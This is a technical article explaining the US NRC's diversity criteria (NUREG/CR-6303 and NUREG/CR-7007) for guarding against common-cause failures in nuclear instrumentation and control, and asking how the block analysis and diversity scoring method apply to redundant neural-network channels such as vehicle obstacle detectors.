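# Scoring the Diversity of Neural Networks with the US Nuclear Regulator's Diversity Criteria

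## The nuclear guidance and the problem it addresses

In safety engineering, diversity means differences between the redundant parts of a protective system that make them less likely to fail together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's civil reactors, sponsored two reports on how to judge such differences. NUREG/CR-6303 (1994), from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, lists the differences that engineers should look for. NUREG/CR-7007 (2010), from a team led from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, turns that list into a score. Both reports concern instrumentation and control (I&C), which covers the sensors, logic and actuation signals that run a plant and shut it down when needed. Engineers who give a safety function to a pair of neural networks, such as detecting obstacles in front of a vehicle, also need to know whether both would fail at once.

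### Two copies and one error

On 28 August 2023 NATS, the company that runs most air traffic control in the UK, lost a primary system and its backup within seconds of each other. The system converts incoming flight plans into a format that the controllers' computers can use. According to NATS's preliminary report (2023), the backup software ran on separate hardware with separate power and data feeds, and the system had processed over 15 million flight plans since 2018 without the primary and backup both failing.

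That morning it received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written for the UK regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), describes what happened next. The software searched for the point at which the aircraft would leave UK airspace. It discarded two candidates because they did not appear in the airline's original plan, and settled on a third, DVL, which did. This DVL was Deauville in France, but the one in the original plan was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which has the same code, so the flight seemed to leave UK airspace long before entering it. The primary system raised an error and disconnected itself, as its designers had intended. The backup took over, applied the same logic to the same plan and disconnected itself too. All this took about 20 seconds. Staff then had to enter plans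 by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 700 to 800, and the CAA estimates that the failure affected more than 700,000 people.

Having two systems did not help because the backup contained the same mistake. It would have helped against a random failure, such as a burnt-out power supply, which strikes one unit at a moment that has nothing to do with the state of its twin. Suppose that each of two units fails on one demand in a thousand. In general,

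P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed).

If the failures are independent, the last factor is B's own failure rate, and the pair fails on one demand in a million. A systematic failure comes from an error in the requirements, the design or the code. Every copy contains the error, which appears whenever the conditions that trigger it arise. For two copies of one program with the same input, the last factor is 1, and the pair fails on one demand in a thousand, as often as a single unit.

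The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 shows how easily designers can protect against random failures and overlook systematic ones. The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, which measure its attitude and motion, with identical hardware and software. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) that the backup stopped 36.7 seconds after the ignition command, when a variable related to horizontal velocity exceeded a limit in the software. The active unit stopped about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The software came from Ariane 4, whose trajectory never produced such values, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times faster. The specification required a unit to shut its processor down on any exception, which is sensible if the fault is random and the other unit still works. The board noted that this rule had switched off two healthy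 units, and attributed the rule to a culture in the programme "of only addressing random hardware failures".

Hardware can also fail from a shared cause. Wyman and Johnson (1997), in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, describe the reactor trip breakers at the Salem nuclear plant, which had unlubricated pivots and springs too weak to overcome the friction. None of them would trip on low voltage. Usually, small differences in manufacture, environment and use spread such failures out over time, so they look random and operators have a chance to notice the first before the last occurs. Software lacks this accidental protection because each copy is exact and redundant computers see nearly the same inputs at nearly the same time. Wyman and Johnson add that good quality control, by making all units alike, may reinforce a common failure that has some other origin.

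A long record of safe service is weak evidence that no such error exists. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023), in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, describe an Airbus A330 landing at Taipei in June 2020, when all three primary flight control computers failed almost simultaneously at touchdown. The crew lost the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes, and stopped the aircraft by manual braking about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles with no other observed fault of this type. People collect such cases because something went wrong, so the cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate, but they do show that the problem can survive rigorous development and long use.

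### Basic terms

Redundancy means providing more equipment than a function needs, so that the function survives the loss of some of it. In a reactor, the redundant unit is the channel, which is one complete path from a sensor input to a protective output. Several channels usually feed a voter, which starts the protective action when enough of them signal for it. The function therefore fails only if a voting majority of the channels fails.

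A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more channels from one shared cause. It is often called a "common-mode failure" in the older nuclear literature, although some engineers keep that term for cases in which the channels also fail in the same way. A common-cause failure requires a latent fault, which is present in more than one channel and has no effect by itself, and a trigger, which activates the fault in those channels at the same time. At NATS, the fault was in the search logic and the trigger was one legitimate flight plan.

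Diversity, whether deliberate or incidental, can act on either the fault or the trigger. Channels with different programs may not contain the same fault, and channels that measure different physical quantities may not meet the same trigger, even if their programs share a flaw. Diversity does not replace independence, which is the physical and electrical separation that keeps a problem in one channel from spreading to another. NATS had separate hardware, power and data feeds, but no diversity in the logic.

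Defence in depth is a broader principle than diversity. A reactor has successive barriers against a release of radiation: the cladding around the fuel, the pressure vessel and the containment building. Its I&C is also layered. A control system keeps the plant in its normal range, a trip system shuts the reactor down if control fails, and a further system starts emergency cooling if both fail. Operators monitor the plant and can act by hand. Defence in depth relies on different barriers, whereas diversity generally provides dissimilar ways of doing the same job within one barrier. However, Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) concede in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* that people have not always defined defence in depth consistently.

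### What changes when a channel learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Engineers choose an architecture, which fixes how the calculations connect, and assemble training data, typically examples paired with the right answers. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's outputs closely match those answers. The network's response to a new input depends on the data, the architecture and the optimisation, and nobody writes down what it should be in each case. A learned channel is a channel whose decision comes from such a network.

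The NATS engineers could find the step where their software went wrong and filter out the flight plans that would trigger the error. When a neural network misses a pedestrian in an odd posture, its engineers usually can't find a faulty line of code to correct. The network's latent fault is a region of possible inputs for which it gives wrong answers, and any input in that region is a trigger.

Two copies of a trained network will fail on the same input, just as two copies of a program do. An engineer can fairly easily avoid an exact copy by training a second network from a different random start, with another architecture, or on other data. The second network will have different weights but may still make the same mistakes.

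### From one reactor design to a general method

The nuclear guidance began with RESAR-414, a design Westinghouse put forward in the late 1970s. NRC advisers described it as a standardised four-loop steam supply system with a new integrated protection system. NUREG-0493, published in March 1979, assessed that protection system on the basis that redundancy deals adequately with random, independent failures, so the remaining concern is multiple failure from a shared cause. Examining every such failure in detail would have required an impossibly large number of analyses, so NRC staff asked for enough separation and diversity between the control, trip and emergency cooling systems that a postulated shared failure would not lead to unacceptable consequences. Most of the later guidance also has the analyst assume that a shared error exists without having to identify it.

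Between 1991 and 1993, analysts applied the same principles to four newer reactor designs. Meanwhile, the staff became concerned about digital computers in safety systems. The NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087* records that in July 1993 the Commission approved its staff's recommendation only in part and adopted a revised position with four requirements. Applicants must assess the defence in depth and diversity of their I&C. They must analyse each postulated common-mode failure against each event in the plant's accident analysis, using realistic assumptions. If such a failure could disable a safety function, they must provide a diverse means of performing either that function or a different one. The main control room must have displays and manual controls that are independent of the safety computers and diverse from them.

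Under the third point, an applicant must also document why the diverse means is unlikely to suffer the same failure. The Commission did not specify what would make that argument convincing, but both later reports try to do so.

Preckshot (1994) rewrote the 1979 method in *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, published as NUREG/CR-6303, so that it no longer depended on the details of RESAR-414. The analyst divides the plant's I&C into blocks, assumes that identical blocks fail together, and checks whether the remaining blocks can still protect the plant. To decide whether two blocks count as identical or diverse, the analyst compares them on six attributes: design, equipment, functional, human, signal and software diversity. Each attribute has a short list of criteria in decreasing order of effect.

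The procedure produces a documented argument, and Preckshot gave no threshold for accepting it. Wyman and Johnson, who also worked at Livermore and thought well of the method, admitted that decisions about what is diverse "are not particularly objective" and depend on engineering judgement. They also observed that analyses are too optimistic much more often than they are too harsh.

### "How much diversity is enough?"

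The difficulty became pressing when plant owners began to replace analogue safety systems with digital ones. In interim guidance, the NRC (2007) still referred applicants to NUREG/CR-6303, but licensees found the method hard to apply, and the NRC had trouble confirming the results. Designers could combine the six attributes, each with several criteria, in many ways, and no document specified which combinations the NRC would accept.

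*Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (NUREG/CR-7007; Wood, Belles and colleagues, 2010) reports that licensees typically concluded that human diversity was the only attribute they could apply with little regulatory uncertainty. Human diversity means using different companies, managers, designers or testers. It is easy to document, since an applicant can name the two organisations. But Preckshot had singled it out as the attribute whose relative importance is hardest to assess. He had also cited evidence, which he called very sparse, that different programmers working from the same requirements too often make similar mistakes. Licensees had therefore settled on the attribute that was easiest to demonstrate, without much reason to think it was the most protective.

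The NRC engaged Oak Ridge to answer a narrower question than Preckshot's: if a safety system needs diversity, "how much diversity is enough?" The 1994 method is still used to determine whether a system needs diversity at all. Wood and colleagues surveyed practice in the aerospace, aviation, chemical and rail industries and at nine nuclear plants outside the United States. From this they derived baseline combinations of criteria, grouped by how much the two systems' technologies differ, and a numerical tool for comparing a proposed design with established ones.

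British research on diverse software had confirmed that nobody can show rigorously that deliberate diversity makes failures independent, and Wood and colleagues acknowledged that the effect of diversity "cannot be quantitatively determined at present". They argued that qualitative evidence favours diversity, and that expert judgement and established practice are a reasonable substitute when its effect can't be measured. This is defensible for a regulator who has to decide on an application, but it means that a design can closely resemble accepted designs while its actual rate of shared failure remains unknown.

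### Legal standing and age

Neither report is binding. Both are contractor reports (the "CR" in their numbers), and the NRC states in NUREG/CR-7007 that legally binding requirements appear only in laws, regulations, licences and orders. US design criteria for reactors, which do have legal force, require functional diversity, or diversity in component design and principles of operation, "to the extent practical". Applicants must meet that requirement but may use methods other than those in the reports to show that they do. The 1994 method has had more influence than its non-binding status suggests, since reviewers used it on all the advanced light-water reactor designs of the 1990s. The policy behind the method has also changed. NRC staff later asked the Commission to accept risk-informed arguments about digital common-cause failure, as Veil describes in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause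 Failures*.

Both reports also predate the wide use of deep neural networks for perception, which began in about 2012. Preckshot's examples of different equipment include the Intel 80386 and 80486 processors, and his example languages are C, Ada and Pascal. Wood and colleagues compare microprocessors with programmable logic chips. In all these cases people wrote the logic, and a reviewer could ask who wrote it, in what language and from which specification.

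Preckshot recommended the analysis wherever a credible potential for common-mode failure exists, and he expected this to hold for new kinds of safety system "whose reliability properties are imperfectly known". Learned channels fit that description well, but it is less clear whether his criteria fit them, because the criteria come from experience with relays, circuit boards and hand-written programs. Two networks can differ in manufacturer, processor, programming language and development team and still have learned from the same images. The designers of a reactor trip system may never see a real demand, but engineers can run both networks on thousands of test inputs and count the coincident failures, where both are wrong. They can therefore test the value of the nuclear criteria for machine learning by checking whether a list of design differences can predict if two networks will fail together.

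## Deciding where diversity is needed

A plant needs diversity only where a shared failure would leave it unprotected, so an analyst uses Preckshot's block method to find those places before scoring diversity.

### Dividing the system into blocks

A block is the smallest part of a system for which an analyst can credibly assume that internal failures, including software errors, will not spread to other parts. Typical blocks are computers, local networks and programmable logic controllers (rugged industrial computers). The analyst does not need to examine what goes on inside a block. Preckshot thought such detail unnecessary because many different errors produce the same wrong output.

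The boundaries between blocks depend on how a failure could spread. Engineers know how to stop physical spread with distance, electrical isolation, shielding and separate power supplies. Logical spread is harder to stop. It happens when one part sends data that another can't handle, or fails to send data that another is waiting for. To contain it, Preckshot looked for one-way communication, no shared memory, software that keeps working when the network fails, and checks on all incoming data. He was sceptical that two programs on one computer are independent because the operating system keeps them apart, since that assumes the operating system has no faults. If two blocks can disturb each other through their outputs, the analyst merges them into one.

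In one pressurised water reactor, the protection system consisted of standard circuit cards in several chassis, and the cards in each chassis shared a data bus. The analysts treated each chassis as a block and assumed that a fault on any card would disable the whole chassis.

Independence therefore comes before diversity. Two channels may have different processors and programs, but if they share a power supply or memory, Preckshot's rule is to assume that they fail at the same time.

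### Failing the identical blocks

In this method, blocks are "identical" if the likelihood of a common-mode failure affecting them simultaneously is "not acceptably low", so two blocks can look different and still count as identical. The analyst judges whether blocks are identical by comparing them on the six attributes of diversity.

The worked examples in Preckshot use a shorter test: whether two subsystems differ significantly "in parameters, dynamics, and logic". Subsystems passed if they combined different sensor inputs by different logic, because their programs would then also differ in code and timing. Subsystems with the same function, the same hardware and similar inputs counted as identical. The analysts didn't treat the shared operating system as a separate source of failure, because the vendor had described it as simple. They added that this assumption would not hold for a complex,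 multitasking operating system.

The analyst then takes each set of identical blocks in turn and assumes that the whole set fails in every redundant division of the protection system. Each output takes the most harmful credible value. If a block contains software, its outputs can take values unrelated to its inputs. A module that must energise to trip the reactor does nothing, and a timer that should detect a stopped processor keeps resetting as if the processor were running. The analyst credits self-diagnostic software only with detecting malfunctions that its designers anticipated. Downstream blocks work correctly but process whatever wrong data they receive.

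The analyst repeats this for each of the 20 or 30 events in the plant's accident analysis, looking for another signal that would start the necessary action. In a sample chart for a pressurised water reactor, the loss of one group of trip computers is tolerable because the reactor still trips on high neutron flux or a high water level in a steam generator. But if the "global trip" subsystems all fail together, no automatic trip works and only the manual one remains.

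The plant passes if its response, calculated under realistic assumptions, stays within set limits. For disturbances that operators expect during the plant's life, the radiation dose may not exceed 10% of the regulatory limit, and the boundary that holds the primary coolant must stay intact. For accidents, the dose may reach the full limit, but the containment must also stay intact.

### Three types of failure

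Preckshot sorted the effects on the plant into three types. In a type 1 failure, the I&C causes a disturbance and also loses the protection against it. This can happen when the control and trip systems share a sensor. A false reading leads the control system to push the reactor towards an unsafe state, and the trip system does not react because it receives the same reading.

A type 2 failure causes no disturbance. The protective channels have lost their function, but nobody notices until an event requires them. The failure has serious consequences only if that event occurs before someone finds and repairs the fault.

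In a type 3 failure, the sensors that should detect an event give anomalous readings. Accident conditions may have changed how an instrument responds, or an unexpected sequence of events may have changed the quantities it measures. For example, a gauge that measures water level from a pressure difference will be wrong if the water's density changes. These failures are unpredictable by definition, so Preckshot recommended enough signal diversity to detect each significant event in another way.

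### Two learned channels

Suppose a vehicle has two neural networks that detect obstacles in camera images. Each runs on its own computer, and a voter applies the brakes if either network reports an obstacle. The worst credible output is usually that both networks report a clear road when there is an obstacle. It could also be a false alarm that brakes the vehicle hard in fast traffic, so the analyst has to examine both cases.

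The definitions of type 1 and type 2 failures apply easily to neural networks. If the software that plans the vehicle's normal path relies on the same networks as the emergency brake, a missed pedestrian can cause a type 1 failure, in which the vehicle drives towards the pedestrian and the brake does not respond. If both networks cannot detect some rare kind of obstacle, the vehicle has a type 2 failure from the day it leaves the factory. Technicians can find a stuck relay through regular tests, but regular tests with familiar images will not reveal this failure.

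The block boundaries depend on what the channels share. Most vision systems first preprocess each image, for instance by resizing it and adjusting its brightness. If one program does this for both networks, it is a block upstream of both, and its failure defeats both. Giving each channel its own copy doesn't help, because the copies are identical blocks. Checking the incoming data doesn't help much either. Preckshot wanted software to check the format and value of its inputs so that bad data could not make it fail, but a badly distorted image can have the right format and permissible pixel values.

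Engineers often save computation by having one large network, a feature extractor, turn the image into a list of numbers that two smaller networks use as input. If all three run on one computer, they form a single block. If the smaller networks have their own computers, the extractor is a separate block that feeds both. Either way, neither channel can detect an obstacle that has no effect on the extracted numbers.

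Each channel ends at the voter's input, so the voter lies outside both. A single voter can defeat both channels if it fails, and so can duplicate voters that run the same code. Preckshot held that no block consists solely of software. But the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), its current guidance for staff who review these analyses, allows a subroutine to be a block and gives a voting routine as an example. A fault in such a block can affect every function that uses it. By the same reasoning, a feature extractor copied unchanged into two computers is a potential common cause of failure, even though the copies never communicate.

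An update service is usually disconnected, but it can install faulty weights in both channels with one release, so the analyst should include it as a block with outputs to both. Engineers can reduce the danger by updating one channel and keeping the other on the older version until they have experience with the new one.

Shared calibration data are harder to place on the diagram. Engineers use these labelled examples to set each network's threshold, which is how confident it must be before it reports an obstacle. If the examples include no night scenes, both thresholds may be wrong at night. Once engineers have stored the thresholds, neither channel needs the data again, so a diagram of the running system does not show the data connecting them. Preckshot included calibration errors among the causes of common-mode failure, so the analyst still has to account for the shared data when deciding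 whether the channels are identical.

### When the only link is a common origin

The training data present the same difficulty on a larger scale. Two networks can have separate cameras, computers and power supplies and still make the same mistakes because they learned from the same images or started from the same pretrained model. Analysts draw block boundaries by tracing how a failure could spread through a running system, but these shared mistakes don't spread, because both networks already contain them. The analysis therefore depends mainly on judging whether the blocks are identical.

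Ordinary software can have a common origin too, but at NATS, for instance, any analyst would have recognised the two copies of one program as identical. Two networks trained separately have different weights throughout, so their files would appear to have little in common even if the networks share an origin.

Preckshot's worked examples do not settle how to classify the networks. They have the same function and similar inputs, which suggests they should be classified as identical, but an applicant could argue that different architectures and weights are different logic. The formal definition is more useful because it depends on the likelihood of simultaneous failure. For neural networks, engineers can estimate this likelihood by counting coincident failures on test inputs.

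If the analyst wrongly calls the networks identical, the designers may add an unnecessary backup, but wrongly calling them diverse means the analysis never considers their joint failure and will miss the vulnerability. Preckshot advised analysts to be generous in deciding which failures are credible and to choose remedies afterwards. For two networks with the same task, this advice favours treating them as identical until there is good evidence that they rarely fail together.

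The analyst then assumes that both networks miss the obstacle and looks for other protection. A simple radar that brakes for any large object ahead might provide it, but the driver probably would not. Preckshot allowed credit for human action only if people have enough information, and enough time to analyse the situation, decide, act and correct their likely errors. Reactor operators may have many minutes for this, but a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres every second.

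### Unfamiliar inputs

Neural networks can give wrong answers on inputs unlike their training data, and Type 3 failures are the closest nuclear counterpart to this well-known weakness. In both cases the system meets conditions that its designers did not foresee and can't list in advance. Preckshot's remedy also makes sense for a vehicle, since fog that hides a pedestrian from a camera may have little effect on radar.

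The two cases differ in where the error occurs. In a type 3 failure, the sensor reading is misleading and the logic applies its rule correctly. A neural network can fail on a sharp photograph of an overturned lorry because its training data contained few of them. A second sensor solves the nuclear problem if it responds normally to the event, but a second network must also interpret its sensor's data correctly. If the camera and radar networks were both trained on data without overturned lorries, both may fail even though their sensors work.

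Conventional trip logic also behaves predictably outside the range its designers expected. A channel that trips above a certain pressure will trip at any higher pressure, provided the sensor reports it. With a neural network, a more extreme input can make a response less likely. Nuclear analysts can at least check for alternative signals for each event on a fixed list, but nobody has a complete list of what a vehicle may meet on the road.

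### What the NRC accepts today

In May 2023 the Commission relaxed the policy behind the method, which had required a diverse means since 1993. Applicants can now show instead that the failure is reasonably prevented or mitigated, or that it is not risk-significant. They must still provide a diverse means if the failure is risk-significant and they can't show that their other measures are adequate. The NRC incorporated this policy in Revision 9 of Branch Technical Position 7-19 in May 2024. The document guides NRC reviewers and does not bind applicants.

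Diversity within the system is still one of the accepted solutions. Each diverse portion must be able to perform the safety function alone, and the portions may not share resources, such as power supplies or memory, whose loss could defeat that function. They also may not share engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect them all. The NRC wrote this tool restriction for conventional digital systems, but it could reasonably cover the software engineers use to label images and train networks. It addresses the problem of common origin more directly than anything in the block diagram. The NRC also warns that the scoring method in NUREG/CR-7007 "has not been benchmarked" and should not be the sole basis for a claim of adequate diversity.

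Applicants can instead rely on testing, but the tests must cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs, every executable path through the logic and every transition between operating modes, and must check all outputs in every case. No camera-based network could meet this standard, because even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 brightness levels has 256^10,000 possible versions, a number with about 24,000 digits. A small network with two inputs of 256 levels each and no memory has only 65,536 input combinations, which engineers could test in full if they knew the right answer to each. Covering every path would add little testing, since a simple network performs the same sequence of calculations on every input.

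The NRC will also consider other measures if the applicant identifies the vulnerabilities those measures address and explains how to demonstrate that they work. Its example is a watchdog timer that does not depend on the system's software and puts the equipment into a safe state. A watchdog would catch a network that stopped responding, but not one that promptly but wrongly reported a clear road. A more relevant measure would be a monitor that recognises unfamiliar images and slows the vehicle. The developer would then have to show that the monitor recognises the images on which both networks fail, which may be as difficult as showing that the networks are reliable.

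For systems less important to safety, applicants may make an easier, qualitative argument based on the system's design features, the quality of its development and its operating experience, supported by a failure analysis. A neural network that advises on maintenance might qualify, but one that trips a reactor would not, because the NRC does not accept this argument for systems of high safety significance.

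The applicant can also accept that the channels may fail together and deal with the consequences. It can credit an existing system, a new diverse system or a manual action, or show that the plant stays within its limits without them. The backup need not be safety-grade equipment if its quality is sufficient. This approach is probably the most practical for neural networks, because a simple conventional backup can be diverse from both networks, and the argument then doesn't depend on how much the networks differ from each other.

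The risk-informed route uses a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of how often different accident sequences would occur. In the simplest version, the analyst assumes that the common-cause failure is certain and calculates how much the plant's risk rises. The failure is not risk-significant if the frequency of core damage rises by less than one in a million per year and the frequency of a large early release of radiation rises by less than one in ten million per year. Standard design, verification and validation are then sufficient if the application also meets the NRC's other principles for risk-informed decisions, which include adequate safety margins.

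The increase in core damage frequency is roughly the number of demands per year multiplied by the probability that the remaining protection fails. Suppose a plant needs the function once in ten years. If the remaining protection fails once in a million demands, the increase is 0.1 × 0.000001, or one in ten million per year, which is below the limit. If it fails once in ten thousand demands, the increase is one in a hundred thousand per year, which is ten times the limit.

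This calculation does not use the neural networks' failure rate, so it is attractive for channels whose reliability is unknown. But it works only if the rest of the plant is so reliable that the networks contribute little to safety. An applicant who needs more credit for the networks can assume a conservative probability below 1, but must justify it. Such figures are hard to obtain even for conventional digital systems. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) attributes the difficulty partly to limited operating experience and inconsistent classification of failures.

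### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

The NRC has proposed or adopted many changes since 2024, but Revision 9 still appears to be current in December 2026. In December 2025, the NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposed adopting a newer edition of the main industry standard for reactor safety systems. In March 2026, the NRC (2026) published a final rule creating a separate licensing framework for advanced reactors. The Commission had already directed that its policy on common-cause failure apply whichever licensing route an applicant takes, so the policy also covers reactors licensed under the new framework.

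On 1 July 2026, the NRC (2026) followed with a much larger proposal to change almost every stage of reactor licensing. The changes would include formal definitions of "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event". These could matter because the staff place digital common-cause failures beyond the design basis, which is why analysts may use realistic instead of conservative assumptions. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) describes a final rule from October 2026, but that rule concerns the use of data from government reactor programmes.

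The change most relevant to diversity is still a draft. In November 2026 the NRC asked for comments on revisions to the guidance behind the qualitative argument (Headwaters Wire, *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance*, 2026). The draft would remove wording that seemed to prevent plant owners from replacing reactor protection systems without prior NRC approval, and would clarify that the qualitative assessment is meant to address software common-cause failure. Revision 9 accepts that assessment only for less important systems, so the final wording will matter to anyone who hopes to use the assessment for a reactor trip.

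## Calculating the diversity score

When a plant needs a second, diverse system, its designers must show that the new system differs enough from the one it backs up. Appendix A of NUREG/CR-7007 gives a method for scoring this difference. The analyst ticks which of 25 criteria the two systems satisfy. Each tick earns points, and the total should reach the average score of a group of existing designs.

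The list follows Preckshot with some changes. Designers had begun to propose safety systems that use programmable chips and other alternatives to conventional computers, so Wood and colleagues split equipment diversity into two attributes, one for the manufacturer and one for the hardware that processes the logic. They also renamed human diversity "life-cycle" and software diversity "logic". A criterion's points equal its own weight multiplied by its attribute's weight. The criterion's weight depends on its rank within the attribute, and the attribute's weight depends on how often existing designs used that attribute.

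### Criterion weights

Preckshot ranked the criteria but gave them no numbers. Michael Waterman, the NRC's project manager for NUREG/CR-7007 and one of its authors, supplied them with a simple rule. In an attribute with N criteria, the criterion of rank r has

criterion weight = (N − r + 1) / (1 + 2 + … + N).

With three criteria the denominator is 6, so the weights are 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, or 0.500, 0.333 and 0.167. With four criteria the denominator is 10, and the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The weights within an attribute always add up to 1 and fall in equal steps.

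Signal diversity, for example, has three criteria. Two systems score 0.500 if they measure different quantities, such as temperature and neutron flux, by different physical effects. They score 0.333 for measuring different quantities by the same effect, and 0.167 for measuring the same quantity with separate sets of similar sensors. A design that meets more than one criterion gets the sum of their scores.

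### Attribute weights

The attribute weights come from 15 reference strategies. Eight come from nuclear plants outside the United States, three from the chemical and rail industries, and four are positions that regulators or researchers had taken on the use of diversity. Wood and colleagues left out the NASA and aviation designs they had surveyed, in which limits on size and weight restrict the options. They also left out three entries that did not rely on diversity to deal with shared failures.

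For each strategy they recorded which criteria it used. They then calculated

attribute weight = total uses of the attribute's criteria / (number of strategies × number of criteria that one design can use together).

Human diversity has four criteria. Seven strategies used different design companies, 5 used different management teams within one company, 15 used different designers or programmers, and 14 used different testers or installers, for a total of 41 uses. Wood and colleagues assumed that one design could use all four criteria, so the weight is 41 / (15 × 4) = 0.683.

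Two attributes need a different divisor. A pair of processors can't have different architectures and also be two versions of the same architecture, so one design can use at most three of the four criteria for logic processing. In design diversity, the first two criteria imply the third. To avoid counting the third twice, Wood and colleagues ignored its implied uses and set the number of usable criteria to one.

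| Attribute | Criteria in rank order, with number of uses | Total uses | Usable together | Attribute weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Different technologies (3); different approaches within a technology (3); different architectures (9) | 15 | 1 | 1.000 |
| Signal | Different quantities, different physical effects (16); different quantities, same effect (13); same quantity, separate similar sensors (10) | 39 | 3 | 0.867 |
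| Software | Different algorithms and logic (16); timing or order of execution (7); runtime environments (9); functional representations, such as programming languages (12) | 44 | 4 | 0.733 |
| Human | Different companies (7); management teams (5); designers or programmers (15); testers or installers (14) | 41 | 4 | 0.683 |
| Logic processing | Different architectures (15); versions of one architecture (0); component integration (9); data flow (5) | 29 | 3 | 0.644 |
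| Functional | Different underlying mechanisms (7); purpose, control logic or means of actuation (16); response times (4) | 27 | 3 | 0.600 |
| Manufacturer | Different makers, different designs (3); same maker, different designs (2); different makers, same design (6); same maker, different versions (4) | 15 | 4 | 0.250 |

### Scoring a reactor protection system

To score a design, the analyst adds up the criterion weights within each attribute, multiplies each sum by the attribute weight, adds the seven results and multiplies the total by 100. Dividing this score by 271 gives the normalised score.

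The worked example in NUREG/CR-7007 concerns a pressurised water reactor whose protection system runs on microprocessors. The owner's analysis found that the plant might exceed its safety limits if a large coolant pipe broke while a common-cause failure disabled the protection logic. The owner first scores the protection system as it stands. Its trip functions use different underlying mechanisms and means of actuation. They also measure different quantities, some by different physical effects and some by the same effect. The method assumes that functions that differ in this way also have different algorithms, and adds credit for that.

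The owner then designs an analogue backup with components from another company. The backup uses a different mechanism and detects the accident from the water level in the pressuriser, the vessel that controls coolant pressure.

| Attribute | Attribute weight | Existing system: criterion weights | Points | Analogue backup: criterion weights | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 66.7 |
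| Manufacturer | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0.400 | 10.0 |
| Logic processing | 0.644 | 0 | 0 | 0.700 | 45.1 |
| Functional | 0.600 | 0.833 | 50.0 | 1.000 | 60.0 |
| Human | 0.683 | 0 | 0 | 0.700 | 47.8 |
| Signal | 0.867 | 0.833 | 72.2 | 0.500 | 43.3 |
| Software | 0.733 | 0.400 | 29.3 | 1.000 | 73.3 |
| Total | | | 152 | | 346 |
| Normalised score | | | 0.56 | | 1.28 |

The existing system scores well below 1.0, and the backup passes comfortably. The worksheet gives the backup 30 points for having a different purpose and a different response time, but the description of the design mentions neither. Without those points, the backup would score 316, or 1.17, and still pass.

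### The pass mark

The divisor is the mean score of the reference strategies, which NUREG/CR-7007 gives as 271 ± 64. A design with a normalised score of 1.0 therefore has as many points as the average reference strategy. Wood and colleagues suggest 1.0 as the acceptance threshold, reasoning that the engineers behind the reference strategies would probably accept a design that scores above the average of those strategies.

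A mean is an odd pass mark, because some of the designs used to calculate it, which the method treats as examples of good practice, must fail unless they all score the same. If ±64 is a standard deviation, a strategy one standard deviation below the mean has a normalised score of only 0.76. Using the lowest score in the group would avoid this problem, but one unusual design would then set the standard for everyone. Wood and colleagues argue that the mean fairly represents both the strategies that used a lot of diversity and those that used little.

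The threshold was less firm a year before publication. In February 2009 Waterman and Wood presented a draft to a subcommittee of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts who advise the NRC. The transcript, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems Subcommittee* (2009), records individual members' questions, not a committee verdict. Waterman said he had not yet settled the acceptable range, but it would be broad and 0.94 should fall well within it. He wanted a screening tool that would show reviewers when a low score deserved a second look. The NRC announced the draft to the public that June in a notice, *Draft NUREG/CR* (2009). The final version sets the threshold at 1.0 and gives no range around it.

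To check the threshold, Wood and colleagues scored two systems of the kind the NRC had reviewed. One was a generic Westinghouse system for an "anticipated transient without scram" (ATWS), a plant disturbance in which the reactor fails to shut down automatically. It scored 291, or 1.07. The other, a diverse actuation system proposed for a pressurised water reactor, scored 336, or 1.24. Both results agree with the NRC's judgement that the systems were diverse enough.

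This is weak support because the check includes no design that the NRC had rejected. A method that gave every design a high score would also pass. Dennis Bley, a member of the subcommittee, made the same point and suggested scoring early versions of designs that the NRC had at first declined to approve. He also wanted evidence that the method gives a low score when a design clearly lacks diversity. The final report scores the example protection system at 0.56, but that system is an illustration constructed to need a backup, so it does not provide the test Bley asked for.

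The ATWS result also depends on a criterion that none of the reference strategies used. The system gets 19 points under this criterion because its processors are different versions of one architecture. Without those points, it would score 271, exactly at the threshold.

### Inherent credit

The spreadsheet automatically adds credit for differences that nearly always follow from another choice, so the analyst doesn't have to tick every criterion that earns points. NUREG/CR-7007 calls these differences "inherent" and those the designer chose on purpose "intentional".

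The two highest criteria for design diversity bring by far the most inherent credit. "Different technologies" means a fundamental difference, such as analogue and digital. "Different approaches within a technology" could mean a microprocessor and a programmable logic chip, which are both digital. Ticking either one adds 12 other criteria:

- different architectures, under design
- different makers of fundamentally different equipment, under manufacturer
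- every criterion for logic processing except different versions of one architecture
- every criterion for human diversity except different management teams within one company
- all four criteria for software diversity

These 12 are worth 16.7 + 10.0 + 45.1 + 47.8 + 73.3, or about 193 points. "Different technologies" is worth 50 points on its own, so ticking only that criterion gives a total of 243 points, or a score of 0.90. "Different approaches within a technology" is worth 33 points on its own and gives a total of 226, or 0.83. In the worked example, 193 of the analogue backup's 346 points come from inherent credit.

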